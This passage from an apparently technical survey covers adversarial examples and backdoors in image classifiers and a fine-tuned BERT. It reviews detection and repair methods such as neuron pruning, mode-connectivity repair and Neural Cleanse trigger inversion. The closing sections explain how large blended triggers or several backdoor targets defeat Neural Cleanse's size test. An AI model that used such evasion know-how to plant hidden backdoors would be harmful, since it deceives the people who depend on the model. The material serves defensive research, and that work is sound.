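Gabriel Goh objected that perturbing an image towards "cat" might add a faint trace of a robust cat feature, which the new network could then learn. Another version of the experiment controls for this by perturbing all images of a class towards the same target class and labelling them as that target, so that all dogs, say, are labelled as cats. A network that learned visible shapes from these images would misclassify nearly every clean image, but the new network got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing would give 10%. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues point out in *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019) that robust features can't explain this accuracy, because they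 still indicate the original class.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features from the data. For each training image, they started from an unrelated image and changed its pixels until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same representation as the original. They gave the new image the original's label. A network trained on these images in the ordinary way was considerably robust on normal test images. When they built the images with an ordinary network instead, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness.

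### Perturbations that fool only one network

The relabeling experiment shows that the perturbations PGD finds contain real information about the classes. It does not show that all adversarial perturbations do. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed ones that don't. To fool a network f into choosing class t, he changed the image x to reduce

L(f, x, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x, y)

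where the fᵢ are ten other networks trained on the same task and y is the correct label. The first term pushes f towards the wrong class, and the second keeps the other networks on the right one. He then repeated the relabeling experiment, moving every class to the next one on the list.

| Perturbation | Fools f | Fools a new network | Accuracy on true labels after training on it | Agreement with shifted labels |
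|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost never fooled a network that had not been used to make them, and networks trained on the perturbed images learned only to match the visible shapes to the wrong labels. He concluded that some adversarial examples are faults of a particular model. Ilyas and his co-authors replied that they had never claimed otherwise, only that useful non-robust features exist, so fixing a model's faults would not be enough to make it robust. They also thought the two results together supported their view, because a new network learned nothing from the same perturbations that failed to transfer.

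Each side is right about the perturbations it studied. Standard PGD usually finds features of the data, and Nakkiran needed an extra term in the loss to avoid them. A planted trigger resembles Nakkiran's perturbations in that a clean network trained for the same task should not respond to it.

Nakkiran also gave an example in which the data have no fragile features. The task is to tell all-black images from all-white ones, with slight pixel noise and 10% of the labels wrong. A simple linear rule withstands changes of up to 0.9 per pixel on a scale where black is −1 and white is +1. A ResNet-18 was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones, a change of 0.01 altered its output on almost every test image. *Adversarial Vulnerability from On-Manifold Inseparability and Poor Off-Manifold Convergence* instead attributes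 vulnerability to training that stops too soon. It argues that standard optimizers learn slowly from directions in which the data vary little, so a network that needs those directions to separate the classes remains vulnerable until training has converged along them. More training can therefore increase or reduce vulnerability, depending on what the network still has to learn.

Another objection is that a feature can be useful to a classifier without being informative about the object in the picture. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, compare non-robust features to a backdoor pattern, which is useful in just this sense. They tested whether non-robust features help a network that learns without labels, such as by matching two altered copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, training this way on the robust dataset gave 79% of the accuracy reached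 with natural images, and training on the non-robust dataset gave 43%. They extracted both kinds of feature from networks trained with labels, which may favor training with labels. Still, the result suggests that many non-robust features are shortcuts for one kind of training. They also found that the robust dataset gave little protection against a stronger set of attacks under an L-infinity limit, so the robustness gained by changing the data alone may be modest.

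### Recovering an image from its representation

Adversarial training visibly changes what a representation contains. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) changed the pixels of one photograph until its representation in the second-to-last layer was close to that of another photograph. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered photograph looked almost the same as before, but with a ResNet-50 trained against L2 attacks, it came to resemble the other photograph. The resemblance appeared even for pictures from classes that the network had never seen.

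Part of the explanation is geometric. If small changes to the input can move the representation only a little, moving it a long way requires a large change. But adversarial training enforces this limit only within a small distance of each training image. The search failed to match the target's representation until it could make changes far larger than that distance, so the effect of the training extends well beyond the perturbations it used.

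Robust networks also make it easier to see what a single unit responds to. To find this out, researchers usually change an image to maximize the unit's activation. On ordinary networks this tends to produce unrecognizable patterns, so researchers add penalties that favor natural-looking images. The penalties make it hard to tell how much of the result comes from the network. Engstrom and colleagues needed no penalty on robust networks. Maximizing one unit's activation added stripes to an image, maximizing another's added red limbs, and a given unit produced the same concept from different starting images. They attribute this to the training objective, which forces the network to ignore changes that people also ignore. Their evidence that people can recognize these concepts is mostly sample images, many of them randomly chosen, and they did not measure how often people agree on what a unit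 shows.

### Why robust networks may be easier to interpret

There is also evidence that making a network more interpretable can make it more robust. Networks became more robust when researchers penalized them for disorderly saliency maps, which show how much each pixel affects the answer. Some techniques designed to improve neither robustness nor interpretability, such as letting units suppress their neighbors, have improved both. One explanation is that people usually can't interpret non-robust features, so removing those features improves both.

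The rival explanation is regularization, any constraint that stops a network from fitting its training data too flexibly. A smoother function might be both harder to fool and easier to interpret, even if fragile features had nothing to do with either. The correlation between robustness and interpretability fits both explanations. The dataset of robust images is some evidence against regularization, because ordinary training on it made networks more robust without any added constraint. But those images were made using an adversarially trained network, and the experiment measured only robustness, not interpretability. Lower superposition could also explain both, since Gorton and Lewis found less of it in adversarially trained toy networks.

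The relevant robustness may belong to individual layers. In their reply to another comment, Ilyas and his co-authors measured how far a small perturbation could move a layer's output, divided by the usual distance between the outputs for two different images. By this measure, the early layers of VGG and AlexNet, two older image classifiers trained in the ordinary way, were almost as stable as those of a robust ResNet. Those layers also work well for style transfer, which repaints a photograph in the style of another picture, but an ordinary ResNet fails at it. A network can have stable and useful early layers even if its final answer is still easy to change.

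### Geometry and accuracy in 45 small networks

Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, used a similar ratio to compare a whole population of networks. Each network had two hidden layers, of 128 and 64 units, and learned from 1,000 MNIST images. They trained networks against three single-step attacks, with five perturbation budgets and three random starting points for each, which makes 45 networks. Three more had ordinary training. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, the attacks add

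ε · sign(g), ε · g/‖g‖₂, or ε · g/‖g‖∞

The first attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The paper calls the others the L2 and L-infinity attacks. The budgets ranged from 2/255 to 32/255 for FGSM and the L-infinity attack, and from 0.125 to 2 for the L2 attack.

The geometric measures compare the last hidden layer's representations of 1,000 clean test images with those of the perturbed versions, after the program M-PHATE reduces them to three dimensions. Normalized displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and perturbed points, divided by the median distance between two clean points. Neighbor recovery is the share of perturbed points whose clean original is among their ten nearest clean points. The maximum mean discrepancy measures the overall difference between the clean and perturbed sets of points, and a permutation test estimates whether chance could explain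 it.

The defenses appeared to rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of measure. Networks trained against the L-infinity attack lost the least accuracy under their own attack. But at the middle budget and above, they had the largest displacement and the lowest recovery, averaged over all three attacks, while FGSM-trained networks had the best values on both.

The reversal comes from comparing different tests. At the second-highest budget, the networks lost the following percentage points of accuracy:

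| Trained against | Under FGSM | Under the L2 attack | Under the L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 59.7 | 46.4 | 12.7 |
| FGSM | 18.6 | 23.9 | 4.1 |
| L2 attack | 23.1 | 22.0 | 5.0 |
| L-infinity attack | 37.8 | 32.0 | 8.9 |

Among the adversarially trained networks, those trained against the L-infinity attack did worst in every column, even under their own attack. They looked best only because that attack is weak. Dividing by ‖g‖∞ changes one pixel by the full ε and the others by less, often much less, whereas FGSM changes nearly every pixel with a nonzero gradient by ε. At this budget, the L-infinity perturbations were on average a quarter as long as those of FGSM.

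The geometric results also look favorable when each network is tested only against the attack used to train it. In that comparison, displacement at the highest budget was 0.133 for the L-infinity-trained networks and 0.206 for the FGSM-trained ones. Ismalej and colleagues acknowledge that tests with the same ε are not equivalent, and that the rankings by geometry and accuracy can agree when every network faces the same attack. Their results therefore support using the same attacks on every network more strongly than they support a conflict between geometry and accuracy.

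The measures show different amounts of improvement. Under FGSM at the highest budget, training against the L-infinity attack reduced displacement more than half as much as FGSM training did, but reduced the loss of accuracy only about a quarter as much. This is to be expected, because moving a representation less far doesn't prevent an error if it still ends up on the wrong side of a decision boundary.

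Using the three-dimensional map also changes the measurements. In the ordinary networks, neighbor recovery under FGSM at the second-highest budget was 87% in the original 64 dimensions but 25% in the map. A defender using a threshold on such a measure would have to set it for the specific way the representations were processed.

### A geometric signal in fine-tuned text classifiers

Ordinary training can also create a geometric difference between clean and attacked inputs. Sapenov and Sapenov (2026), in *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, looked for one in BERT, a language model with 12 layers, after fine-tuning it to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used the Jacobian of each layer, the matrix that gives the rate at which each output number changes with each input number. Its singular values show how much the layer stretches small changes in different directions.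 Their measure is the condition number

κ = σ_max / σ_low

the ratio of the largest stretch to a low one. If a layer stretches one direction by 10 and another by 0.5, κ is 20. A high value means that the layer amplifies some changes far more than others.

Sapenov and Sapenov attacked the classifier with TextFooler and PWWS, which replace words, and with DeepWordBug, which alters characters. They report the detection AUC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked sentence has a higher κ than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing at random would give an AUC of 0.5.

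| Attack | AUC at layer 12, fine-tuned | AUC at layer 12, base model |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.907 | 0.517 |
| PWWS | 0.859 | 0.502 |
| DeepWordBug | 0.847 | 0.545 |

For TextFooler, the average κ was 20.2 on clean sentences and 38.5 on attacked ones. The values for layers 1 to 9 were close to chance in both models.

Sapenov and Sapenov conclude that fine-tuning creates the signal, because the two models had the same architecture, received the same sentences, and differed only in fine-tuning. They suggest that fine-tuning places the boundary between positive and negative reviews in the last layer, and that every successful attack has to cross it into a region where κ is high.

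The comparison shows that the signal depends on fine-tuning, but not that high κ makes a sentence easy to attack. The base model has no boundary between positive and negative reviews, so the attacked sentences aren't adversarial examples for it. High κ might just mark sentences close to the boundary, including clean ones that are ambiguous. Sapenov and Sapenov say that κ is independent of the classifier's confidence, which would be evidence against this explanation.

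A more serious problem is that an abstract of the same conference work, *The Adversarial Conditioning Paradox*, reports the opposite sign. In this version, attacked sentences have lower condition numbers than clean ones, and the difference is in the early layers. The AUC there is 0.72 for TextFooler and 0.75 for DeepWordBug, while the 0.59 for PWWS could be due to chance. The two findings don't directly contradict each other because they concern different layers, but the layer 12 results were reported alongside almost no signal in the early layers. Until someone replicates the work, it's unclear which pattern a detector should look for.

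### Correlation and intervention

These results bear on the first premise of the argument for detection, that vulnerability depends on internal structure. Adversarial training is an intervention, but it changes robustness and representations together, so it can't show which causes the other. To some extent they are the same change, since a network whose last representation barely moves under small perturbations will rarely change its answer. Displacement and κ correlate with vulnerability, but none of these experiments altered either one separately to test whether robustness would change.

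Experiments that change the training data give stronger evidence. Using ordinary training, Ilyas and colleagues made networks more robust by replacing the images, and Nakkiran made one fragile by adding noise to an easy task. These experiments show that vulnerability depends on what a network has learned, but they change the representation only indirectly. The direct evidence still comes from the small networks in which experimenters controlled how much the class directions overlapped.

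The premise therefore holds, but it is not enough for a detector, which has to infer from a measurement why a network is easy to fool. Fragile features, overfitting, interference and a planted trigger can all bring a decision boundary close to clean inputs.

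## What a backdoor changes inside a network

When a backdoor's trigger is added to a photograph of a truck, it must outweigh the strong evidence for "truck" without affecting how the network classifies clean photographs of trucks. The usual explanation is that training on triggered images gives the network a shortcut, a direction in its representations that moves almost any input into the target class. Such a shortcut should leave traces, and researchers have looked for them in the network's adversarial examples, its neurons and the shape of its loss.

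### A shortcut into the target class

Suppose the target class's logit is at most 4 below the highest logit on any clean image, and the trigger raises it by 6 relative to all the others. The target class then wins by at least 2 on every triggered image. A single coordinate of the network's last representation could produce this effect if it were 0 on clean images and 1 on triggered ones, with a weight of 6 in the target's logit and 0 in the others. Clean accuracy would not suffer, because the weight has no effect when the coordinate is 0.

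If the coordinate rises in proportion to the trigger's strength, two-thirds of the full strength brings even the hardest image to the decision boundary. A clean network may have gaps of the same size, but closing them would normally take a different change for each image.

The shortcut is small by some measures, but not by L2 length. At two-thirds strength, the corner square still has an L2 length of about 3.5, down from about 5.2 at full strength. That is far longer than the perturbations that usually fool an ordinary classifier, so a backdoor could leave the L2 margins of clean images almost unchanged.

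Training can produce such a direction because the triggered images in a dirty-label attack all have the same label, whatever they show, so their gradients should push the weights in similar directions. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 20 attacks and 32 defenses, measured this agreement for the Blended attack, which mixes a faint picture into the whole image. The measure was the squared average of each weight's gradient divided by that gradient's variance across images. This ratio was much larger for triggered images than for clean ones, especially early in training.

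Networks also tend to learn triggered images sooner than clean ones. The loss on triggered images usually fell faster under Blended and under SIG, an attack that overlays faint stripes. BadNets was an exception, and Wu and colleagues suggest that the random alterations applied to images during training disrupt its small patch.

The network doesn't necessarily learn the exact trigger. On CIFAR-10, a network backdoored with a patch in the top left corner also responded to a patch in the top right, but not in either bottom corner. This pattern did not appear on CIFAR-100. With the Blended and SIG attacks, stronger triggers generally worked better, as expected if the trigger pushes the representation along a fixed direction.

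### Adversarial examples that resemble triggered images

If a backdoor creates a shortcut into its target class, an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong class, may find it. In *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Mu, Niu and colleagues (2022) ran untargeted attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers with and without a backdoor. The clean network's adversarial examples were spread roughly evenly over the nine wrong classes (an exactly even split would put about 11% in each). With a backdoor, more than 40% landed in the target class, whichever of the ten classes the attacker had chosen. The trigger was WaNet, which warps the image slightly instead of adding a pattern.

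Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, found the same tendency with other triggers and datasets, and with both L2 and L-infinity attacks. They also used the output of the network's last convolutional layer to measure how similar the adversarial examples were to triggered images. The table gives the average L2 distance from the backdoored network's adversarial examples to triggered images and to adversarial examples made on a clean network. GTSRB is a set of German traffic signs, and the dynamic trigger uses a different pattern for each image.

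| Trigger | CIFAR-10, to triggered images | CIFAR-10, to clean network's examples | GTSRB, to triggered images | GTSRB, to clean network's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.97 | 2.09 | 0.87 | 1.18 |
| SIG | 0.93 | 1.86 | 0.33 | 1.41 |
| Blended | 0.82 | 1.60 | 0.22 | 1.10 |
| Dynamic | 0.75 | 1.64 | 1.06 | 1.45 |
| WaNet | 0.90 | 2.64 | 1.10 | 1.84 |

The adversarial examples were closer to the triggered images in every case. Niu and colleagues suspect that both activate the same "backdoor neurons". But the distances come from a layer just before the final classification, where images that receive the same classification tend to have similar representations. Many of the adversarial examples and nearly all the triggered images are classified as the target class, so they would be close together even if the network processed them differently. In the paper's two-dimensional map of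 the features, clean images of the target class lie in the same region. A better test would have compared these distances with the distances from the adversarial examples to clean images of the target class.

A theorem for linear classifiers gives some support to the idea of a shared route. Suppose the attacker adds a fixed pattern P to ℓ training images. If r is the adversarial perturbation, K the number of classes and τ the margin on clean images, then under certain conditions on τ and the attack budget, the share of r's length that lies along P is at least

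(√2 − 1)ℓ|P|² / √[ (√2 − 1)²ℓ²|P|⁴ + (ℓ|P|² + √2K/(e^τ + K))² ]

Niu and colleagues conclude that r is very similar to P, but the bound guarantees much less. However many images the attacker poisons, it never exceeds

(√2 − 1) / √[ (√2 − 1)² + 1 ] ≈ 0.38

which corresponds to an angle of 67.5 degrees between r and P. This is still far from chance, since two random directions among the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.02.

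The most convincing evidence comes from Mu and colleagues, who fine-tuned backdoored networks on their own adversarial examples with the correct labels. If these examples use the trigger's route, the training should break the link between the trigger and the target class. Niu and colleagues tested this on ten ImageNet classes with a small set of clean images. Ordinary fine-tuning on those images left a BadNets backdoor with an attack success rate of 95.8%, while fine-tuning on adversarial examples reduced it to 1.7%. On CIFAR-10 the difference was much smaller, because ordinary fine-tuning had already reduced the rate from 100% to 6.5%. Adversarial fine-tuning also reduced clean accuracy on the ImageNet classes by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 0.5 for ordinary fine-tuning, so part of its success may come from changing the network more.

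### Channels that amplify small changes

A convolutional layer applies many small filters to its input, and each filter produces a map of activations called a channel. For a small trigger to have a large effect, some channels may have to amplify it. Channel Lipschitzness measures how much a channel could amplify a change in the input image, and is defined as the Lipschitz constant of the function from the image to that channel's output.

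A channel's Lipschitz constant with respect to the network's input can be bounded in the same way as a whole network's, by multiplying the constants of the earlier layers by the channel's own. For a simple channel that outputs w·h, where h is the previous layer's output, the channel's own constant is the length of w. If the earlier layers together have a constant of 3, a channel with weights (0.3, 0.4) has a bound of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, and one with weights (3, 4) has a bound of 3 × 5 = 15. The earlier layers contribute the same factor to every channel in the layer, so ranking the channels requires only their own weights.

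In 2022, Zheng and colleagues introduced channel-Lipschitzness pruning. It calculates a bound on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input, then removes the channels whose bounds are far above the average for their layer. The method uses only the network's weights, so it needs neither clean images nor the trigger. However, it may also remove useful channels, because a channel can have a high bound when it amplifies something the task depends on.

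Wu and colleagues found that the attack success rate after this pruning usually rose with the poisoning rate. They attribute this to more neurons taking part in a heavily trained backdoor, which makes it harder to remove them all and keep clean accuracy. The result also depended strongly on the threshold for removing a channel, and a defender without the trigger has no direct way to tell which threshold is right.

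Another of their measurements supports the idea that some neurons specialize in the trigger. They showed networks an equal mix of clean and triggered images, found the images that activated each neuron most, and calculated the share with the trigger. They recorded the highest share in each layer. Across three architectures, these shares were higher in the networks where the attack succeeded more often.

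### Attacking the weights

In 2021, Wu and Wang looked for neurons involved in a backdoor by attacking the network's weights instead of its input. The attack multiplies each neuron's weights by a factor close to 1 and similarly changes its bias (the constant added to its input), with both changes chosen to raise the loss on clean images. According to an earlier version of *BackdoorBench*, they found that neurons involved in a backdoor are more sensitive to this attack than others. Their method, adversarial neuron pruning, removes the sensitive neurons.

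The toy network with a reserved coordinate gives a possible reason. The coordinate is 0 on clean images, so multiplying the weights that leave it has no effect on those images. But if an attack on the bias raises the coordinate from 0 to 0.7, the target's logit rises by 0.7 × 6 = 4.2 on every image, enough to overcome the largest gap of 4. A small change to one neuron then sends all clean images to the target class. In a real network, the backdoor may be spread over many neurons, and changing any one of them would have less effect.

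The number of neurons removed suggests that it often is. Against a SIG backdoor on CIFAR-10, the method removed 328 neurons at a poisoning rate of 5% and 466 at 10%, though some of them may have been unrelated to the backdoor.

In *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) retested adversarial neuron pruning against newer attacks and on a larger dataset. They gave the defender 5% of the clean training data and counted a repair as successful if it brought the attack success rate below 15%. On CIFAR-10, pruning succeeded in 7 of 16 tests. On 100 ImageNet classes, 15 of the attacks started with a success rate above 15%, and pruning brought only one of them below that level. At a poisoning rate of 1%, pruning reduced the success rate of the BadNets attack to 0.04% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 93.6% on ImageNet.

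The experiments on the two datasets also used different networks, a ResNet-18 and the larger ResNet-50, so image size isn't the only possible cause. Niu and colleagues had more success with the same pruning on a ResNet-18 and ten ImageNet classes, where it reduced BadNets to 3%. Some backdoors therefore leave some networks highly sensitive to weight changes, but a defender can't assume that this sensitivity will be present.

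### The curvature of the loss

A backdoor might also affect how steeply the loss rises when all the weights change together. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its largest eigenvalue λ is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction. At a minimum, moving the weights by a distance s in that direction raises the loss by about

λs² / 2

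Wu and colleagues estimated λ for backdoored CIFAR-10 classifiers separately on clean and triggered images, using 1,024 images at a time. On triggered images, the loss was sharp for three attacks that adapt the trigger to each image (WaNet, Input-Aware and SSBA), but flatter than on clean images for SIG, LF (which adds a smooth low-frequency pattern) and TrojanNN (which optimizes a patch to activate chosen neurons).

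BadNets didn't fit this division, because it uses the same patch on every image but had a sharp loss. Wu and colleagues think the patch may activate a path of high values through the network, giving some layers large Lipschitz constants.

Measuring the loss on triggered images requires the trigger, so a defender without it cannot measure most of these differences. On clean images the loss was usually flat. The exception was WaNet, where λ was 176.2, so moving the weights by 0.1 in the worst direction would raise the loss by about 0.88. Curvature, like the superposition measure ‖W‖² / m, depends on the scale of the weights, which makes λ difficult to compare between networks from different sources.

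### Paths between networks

Two networks with the same architecture can reach similar accuracy with very different weights. Halfway along a straight line between them, accuracy may be poor, but researchers can often find a curved path along which the loss stays low. This is called mode connectivity. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, used the curve

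φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two networks and t runs from 0 to 1. The trainer keeps both ends fixed and adjusts θ to minimize the average loss at random points on the curve. At t = 0.1, the resulting network has the weights 0.81w₁ + 0.18θ + 0.01w₂.

Zhao and colleagues connected two backdoored networks in this way using only clean images. Minimizing the loss on these images favors ordinary accuracy but does not favor preserving the response to the trigger. The two CIFAR-10 networks had attack success rates of at least 98% and clean accuracies of 85% and 87%. With 2,500 clean images, the network at t = 0.1 on the path had an attack success rate of 1.1% and a clean accuracy of 88%. With 50 images, it had an attack success rate of 2.5% and a clean accuracy of 63%, compared with 2.8% and 46% for ordinary fine-tuning.

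On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the path removed the backdoor more effectively than fine-tuning did. With 250 clean images, both methods gave 89% clean accuracy, but the attack success rate was 63% after fine-tuning and 4.3% with the path.

Random changes to the weights had almost the opposite effect. After Zhao and colleagues added noise to one of the CIFAR-10 networks, its clean accuracy fell to 21%, but its attack success rate was still 97%. The backdoor might be more resistant to random damage than the rest of what the network had learned, or the damaged network might have begun to favor the target class in general. In either case, a backdoor can be highly sensitive to an adversarial change in the weights without being fragile under random changes.

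Zhao and colleagues used the same kind of path to study adversarial robustness. They connected ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, trained each path with the standard loss, and attacked nine networks along it with PGD. The standard loss showed no barrier, but the loss under attack peaked between the ends. The height of the peak closely followed the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the input image.

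This barrier also appeared between two adversarially trained networks, so it doesn't simply separate ordinary networks from robust ones. It was lower between two ordinary networks. When Zhao and colleagues trained the path adversarially, they could find a robust connection between two networks of the same kind. The barrier therefore depends partly on the loss used to train the path. The standard loss doesn't penalize a path for losing robustness or a backdoor.

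### Moving away from the backdoor by renumbering neurons

A defender often has only one suspect network. In that case, Zhao and colleagues fine-tune a copy on clean images and use it as the other end of the path. When Peng and colleagues tested this repair, it succeeded in one of 16 tests on CIFAR-10, and on ImageNet it defeated none of the 15 attacks that had worked before the repair. They attribute the failures to the short distance between the two ends of the path. Slight fine-tuning can leave the copy in the same low-loss region as the original, and the loss on triggered images then stays low along the whole path.

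Their alternative uses a symmetry of neural networks. Renumbering the neurons in a layer, and rearranging the weights of the next layer to match, leaves every output unchanged. Suppose that neuron 1 responds to the trigger and neuron 2 to wings. In the renumbered copy, these roles are swapped. Averaging the weights of the original and the copy produces a network in which both neurons have a mixture of the two roles. Training on clean images can then restore the response to wings, but provides no training signal to restore the response to the trigger.

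Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity first renumbers the network's neurons to make each layer's features as different as possible from the original's. It then trains a curve between the original network and the renumbered copy, and takes the network at t = 0.4 on that curve. This raises the loss on triggered images, but also on clean ones. The second stage renumbers the new network to match the original as closely as possible, trains another curve between the two, and again takes the one at t = 0.4. This recovers much of the clean accuracy. Peng and colleagues run both stages three times.

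The method reduced the attack success rate to below 15% in every reported CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test. Clean accuracy fell more on ImageNet, dropping from 84.9% to 75.9% in the test with the Blended trigger at a 1% poisoning rate. The method can also repair image encoders trained without labels, because it reuses the original training procedure.

Peng and colleagues prove that a greater mismatch between the ends of the curve gives a higher upper bound on the loss along it. The loss itself may not be higher, so the theorem makes the repair plausible without guaranteeing that it removes a backdoor, and the evidence that it works comes from experiments.

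### Repair without detection

Fine-tuning, pruning and path training all change a network whether or not it had a backdoor. Pruning can remove a sensitive channel from a clean network, and a curve between renumbered copies can lower a clean network's accuracy. A large fall in the attack success rate would show that the repair had removed a backdoor, but only someone with the trigger can measure that rate. By contrast, Niu and colleagues point out that model-level detection can identify a backdoored network but leaves the backdoor in place.

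A repaired copy of a network can still help with input-level detection, because it should agree with the original on most clean images and disagree on triggered ones. Niu and colleagues measured agreement as the cosine similarity between the two networks' logits and flagged the images with the lowest values. They checked a set of CIFAR-10 images that included 500 with a trigger, and caught 455 of these for BadNets, 473 for SIG and 483 for Blended. A defender who has only clean images can't use this comparison to find a trigger.

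A backdoor almost certainly changes a network's internal structure in some way, because a network that responds to a trigger must compute something that a clean one doesn't. Detection requires a change that recurs across attacks and that a defender can measure. Sensitive neurons and sharp curvature don't recur reliably, and measuring trigger-specific neurons directly requires triggered images. Most of the evidence comes from small image classifiers, and Zhao and colleagues' path experiments used only patch triggers. The most promising sign of a backdoor is that adversarial examples tend to be classified as the target class. This tendency appeared with patches, blended pictures, stripes and warped images, and a defender can look for it using only clean images.

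## Searching for a hidden trigger with small perturbations

An untargeted attack on a backdoored network tends to push images into the backdoor's target class, but it computes a different perturbation for each image and so gives only a vague idea of the trigger. Trigger inversion searches for one small change that sends many different inputs to the same class. If a small change works for one class and the other classes need much larger ones, that class is probably the target of a backdoor, and the change may be a rough copy of the trigger.

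Let δ(t) be the size of the smallest change that sends nearly all inputs from other classes to class t. If t is the target of a backdoor with trigger T, then

δ(t) ≤ |T|

because the trigger is itself such a change. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, added the expectation that δ is far larger for every clean class, since no shortcut leads there. The inequality is almost a matter of definition, but the expectation about clean classes is an assumption. It can break down in adversarially trained networks, and natural backdoors violate it in clean ones. The search may also miss the smallest change, in which case the inequality is no help.

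### A mask and a pattern

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger by two arrays of numbers. The pattern Δ gives a color for every pixel, and the mask m gives a number between 0 and 1 that determines how much of that color replaces the original:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

For the 3 × 3 corner square, the mask would be 1 on nine pixels and 0 everywhere else, so its L1 norm, the sum of its entries, would be 9. This norm suits a patch better than the L2 length of the pixel changes because it roughly counts the replaced pixels, regardless of how much each one changes.

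For every class t, the defender keeps the network's weights fixed and uses gradient descent on m and Δ to minimize

average over clean x of ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ · ‖m‖₁

The first term is the classification loss with t as the desired answer, so it falls as the network assigns more images to class t. The second falls as the mask shrinks. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the network still assigns more than 99% of the clean images to t. The mask can take fractional values because gradient descent needs to change it gradually, although a real patch either covers a pixel or doesn't.

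### When is a mask too small?

A network with ten classes yields ten masks, and their usual size depends on the images and the network. Neural Cleanse therefore compares the masks with one another. It scores each by its distance from the median, divided by a measure of the typical distance:

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

MAD, the median absolute deviation, is the median of the mask sizes' distances from their median. The factor 1.4826 makes the divisor equal to the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class is suspect if its mask is smaller than the median and its score is above 2.

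Suppose the masks have sizes 52, 48, 55, 60, 47, 50, 58, 53, 49 and 12. The median is 51, and the distances from it are 1, 3, 4, 9, 4, 1, 7, 2, 2 and 39. Their median is 3.5, so the scaled deviation is 1.4826 × 3.5, or about 5.2. The smallest mask scores 39/5.2, about 7.5, which is far above the threshold.

An ordinary standard deviation would work less well here. It is 13.5, mostly because of the 12 itself, so the suspicious mask scores only 2.7. With ten values, no score computed this way can exceed 2.85, however small the mask.

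The threshold of 2 is loose for networks with many classes. If the sizes of clean masks were normally distributed, about 2.3% would be small enough to be flagged by chance. A clean network with ten classes would then have about a 21% chance of a false alarm, and one with 1,283 classes would produce about 29 false alarms. Wang and colleagues tested a backdoored network that recognized 1,283 faces, and their rule flagged 23 clean classes along with the backdoor's target class. It flagged none in the clean version of the same network, so the normal distribution is only a rough guide. They consider such false alarms harmless because repairing the flagged classes reduced accuracy by less than 1%. That is reasonable if the defender plans to repair the network anyway, but less so if the defender has to decide whether a supplier tampered with it.

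### What the search recovers

Wang and colleagues tried the method on six backdoored networks. In four, the trigger was a BadNets-style white square in a corner of the image, covering about 1% of it. The other two had TrojanNN triggers. All six networks scored above 3, while their clean counterparts scored below 2.

The recovered triggers were smaller than the planted ones. For traffic signs, the mask size was 14.7 instead of the original 16. For the larger of the two face networks with a white square, it was 171 instead of 576. In all four networks with a white square, the search placed its trigger where the planted one was. In the networks backdoored with TrojanNN, it found a quite different trigger in another part of the image, at most a sixth as large as the planted one (311 instead of 3,481 in one case).

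The difference matters because a defender might use the recovered trigger to check whether a repair worked. In one of the TrojanNN networks, removing 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, starting with those that responded most to the recovered trigger, reduced that trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

Retraining was more successful. Wang and colleagues stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of a set of clean images, kept the correct labels, and trained each network on the set for one pass. The original trigger's success rate fell to 6.7% or less in all six networks. The same training without the stamp left the success rate above 93% in the four networks whose original trigger was a white square. An imperfect copy of the trigger can therefore be enough to remove the backdoor.

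### Large triggers and many targets

An attacker can defeat the comparison of mask sizes by using a larger trigger. On 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs, Wang and colleagues could detect white squares up to about 14 × 14 pixels, or 19% of the image. The limit was 18% for handwritten digits and 39% for the network that recognizes 1,283 faces, where a clean class needs a larger mask.

A faint picture spread over a whole photograph is easy to overlook, unlike a white square covering a fifth of it. If the picture replaces a tenth of every pixel's color in a 32 × 32 image, its mask size is 0.1 × 1,024, or about 102. That is twice the size of the ordinary masks in the worked example, so Neural Cleanse can succeed only if it finds a more compact change that activates the same backdoor.

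An attacker can also hide backdoors by planting several with different targets. If the attacker in the worked example had also targeted the classes with masks of 47, 48 and 49, so that four of the ten masks had size 12, the median would still be 51, but the scaled deviation would rise to 11.9 and the small masks would score 3.3. If the class with a mask of 50 were targeted too, the median would drop to 32, halfway between the two groups, and the score would drop to 0.67. Real networks reached the limit with a smaller share of classes targeted. Detection worked for up to three of the ten digits and became very difficult with more than eight of the 43 traffic signs. The search still recovered the right triggers in the traffic-sign networks, so a person looking at the masks might have noticed the backdoors that the rule missed.

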